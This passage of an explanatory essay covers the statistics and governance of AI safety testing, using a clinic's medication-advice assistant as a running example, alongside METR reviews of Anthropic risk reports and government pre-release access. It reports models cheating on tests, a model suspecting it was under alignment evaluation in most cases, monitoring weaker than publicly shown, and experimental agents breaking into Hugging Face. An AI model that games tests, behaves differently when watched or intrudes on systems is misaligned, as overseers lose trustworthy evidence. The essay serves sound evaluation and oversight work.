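| Clean trials | Upper bound | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | up to 100 |
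| 30 million | 0.00001% | up to 1 |

The true failure rate may be well below this bound, or even zero, so the test doesn't show that the system fails 10,000 times a day. But a developer with ten million uses a day can't rule that out from 3,000 clean trials. The clinic, with about 10,000 replies a year, can rule out much more than ten dangerous answers a year. Even ten would be too many for advice about warfarin, so the test alone doesn't justify letting the assistant answer such questions without a pharmacist.

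The same calculation applies in industries with stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4, the highest level in a safety standard for industrial equipment, as requiring a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that would take 300,000 trials without a failure. An aircraft would have to fly for some 340,000 years without a catastrophic error to demonstrate the American aviation target of one per billion flight hours. No industry can establish rates that low by sampling alone, so engineers also have to rely on backup systems, analysis of how parts fail, and records from equipment already in use.

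The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the clinic asks 300 questions ten times each, it gets 3,000 clean answers but has tried only 300 questions. A question that always fails could easily be missing from the set, so the bound on the share of such questions depends on the 300 questions and is 1%. Testing reworded versions of the same question has the same problem.

Random testing can miss weaknesses that an attacker could find. If one wording in a million defeats the assistant's safeguards, a random sample of 3,000 wordings has only a 0.3% chance of including one that does. An attacker may find such a wording within an afternoon by improving on earlier attempts rather than sampling at random.

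A clean test also provides no evidence about how the assistant handles kinds of questions missing from the sample. If 5% of next year's questions concern a drug that came on the market after the test, the assistant could get all of them wrong without contradicting the result. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 5.1%, even though the clinic's test had indicated a maximum of 0.1%.

### Wrong answers, seen questions and careless graders

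Testers sometimes don't know when an answer is wrong, although everything so far assumes that they do. For example, 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had errors. If all of these errors had been wrong answer keys, a perfect agent would have scored 52%, and a developer could have raised that score only by teaching its agent to make the benchmark's mistakes. The clinic can catch many such errors cheaply by having a pharmacist review each question on which several good models give the same answer and are marked wrong.

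A model may also have seen the test questions in training. Suppose it has memorised the answers to 100 of 500 questions and gets 80% of the others right. It will score 84% on the test but only 80% in use. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, researchers submit models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't help the clinic directly. The clinic's questions are new, but they may not stay secret if it sends them to a developer that trains on customers' messages. The clinic should get the developer to promise not to train on them, or write new questions for each round.

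Automated graders also introduce errors. AISI built a monitor to detect models that cheat in tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases people had identified by hand. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

The effect on the clinic's results can be large. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are bad, and the grader flags 90% of the bad answers and 2% of the good ones. It will flag 2.88% of all answers, which makes the assistant look nearly three times as bad as it is. If the clinic has measured the grader's error rates, it can work backwards:

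true rate = (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%

When a grader flags no answers in a test, it may have missed some failures. If it detects only half of all dangerous answers, 3,000 answers without a flag give an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of dangerous answers, instead of the 0.1% a perfect grader would give.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

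### Developers' tests and outside reviewers

Developers know their models best and can test them first. They also lose money if a test delays a release, and they choose which results to publish. Outside reviewers have fewer reasons to be lenient, but they depend on the developer for access. A series of reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what outside reviewers can add.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an assessment of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited kinds of misalignment. From these claims, it concludes that the overall risk is "low".

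Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

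Both documents describe the risk as low, but the reason it is low matters more than their agreement. The conclusion might still hold for the next model if safeguards kept the risk low, but it weakens with every improvement in ability if the model was just not capable enough to pose a greater risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Such a veto can still distort the public record, because the public doesn't see the reviews a company blocks.

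METR had raised a similar objection in May. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but said that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR criticised Anthropic's survey of how people used the model for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results. METR instead based its agreement on its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

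For a November assessment, Anthropic gave METR far more non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other AI developers. The public therefore has to take more on trust than it did with the earlier assessment, which was based on less information.

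Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the reviewers were competent. She adds that companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove, so reviewers should investigate independently as well as auditing what they are given. Trade secrets and dangerous details justify some redactions, but a company that can remove the key evidence should at least let reviewers say what kind of evidence is missing, as Anthropic did here.

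METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also questions testing each model when it goes on sale, and describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before release, and some models never reach the public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still experimental, so testing them at release would have been too late.

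### Government access before release

AISI tests some companies' models before release. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

The Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

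Unlike private reviewers such as METR, a government can examine classified threats and stop a release. But if nobody outside the government knows which tests it runs or what counts as passing, developers can't prepare and the public can't tell whether a delay was about safety. Thirty days is also short for tests that need expert judgement. Ten specialists each grading 100 answers a day could grade about 20,000 in a month's working days. Even if they found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.015%, or up to 1,500 failures a day at ten million daily uses.

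### Fixed thresholds or judgement

The clinic's plan sets the conditions for release in advance. The main reason to do this is that people judge results differently once they want to launch. If the test produces two dangerous answers, someone may argue for release anyway because both questions were oddly worded and the receptionists' hours have already been changed. Fixed conditions also let outsiders check whether the clinic followed them.

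Thresholds are cruder than they look, however, because test results depend partly on luck. Take the condition of no dangerous answers in 3,000 questions:

| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

A fairly safe assistant will fail the test about a quarter of the time, and a much worse one will occasionally pass. Repeating the test on new questions until the assistant passes defeats its purpose, since an assistant with a rate of 1 in 1,000 has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. The plan must therefore require the team to find and fix the cause of a failure before testing again, and to keep earlier failures on the record.

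Another reason for flexibility is that robustness depends on the use, as Tamponi and colleagues point out. For example, resistance to deliberate attack is crucial for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's model for forecasting the spread of a virus. A single threshold for all AI systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others. This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but not against the clinic setting its own.

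A harder problem is that tests stop distinguishing between models once the models do too well on them. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated in this way. A threshold on a saturated test no longer measures anything useful. Assessment can also become a routine, and a practitioner warns in Corporate Compliance Insights that a company can become very good at showing it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. NIST's draft is meant to avoid this by making organisations start from their objectives.

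Anthropic has moved towards relying on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute over the latest version of the company's safety framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that it abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Thresholds written before anyone understood the risks may forbid something harmless or allow something terrible. But a commitment that a company can revise whenever it becomes inconvenient gives little protection to the people who relied on it.

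METR's finding about the early warning threshold complicates the choice, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the models had crossed it. A fixed threshold still requires judgement if what it measures is vague. Fixed thresholds work much better for narrow failures, such as sending a prescription without approval, because anybody can see from the logs whether one occurred.

The clinic can reasonably set fixed limits for failures that are severe and easy to define, and use judgement for the rest. If the assistant sends even one unapproved prescription in testing, for example, nobody should have the authority to dismiss it as a fluke. But if the assistant scores 2.3 points lower on machine-translated questions than on ordinary ones, the clinic might still launch it and have a pharmacist answer the patients who need translation until the developer improves the model. The person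 who makes that decision should write down the reasons before launch and should not have a budget that depends on it.
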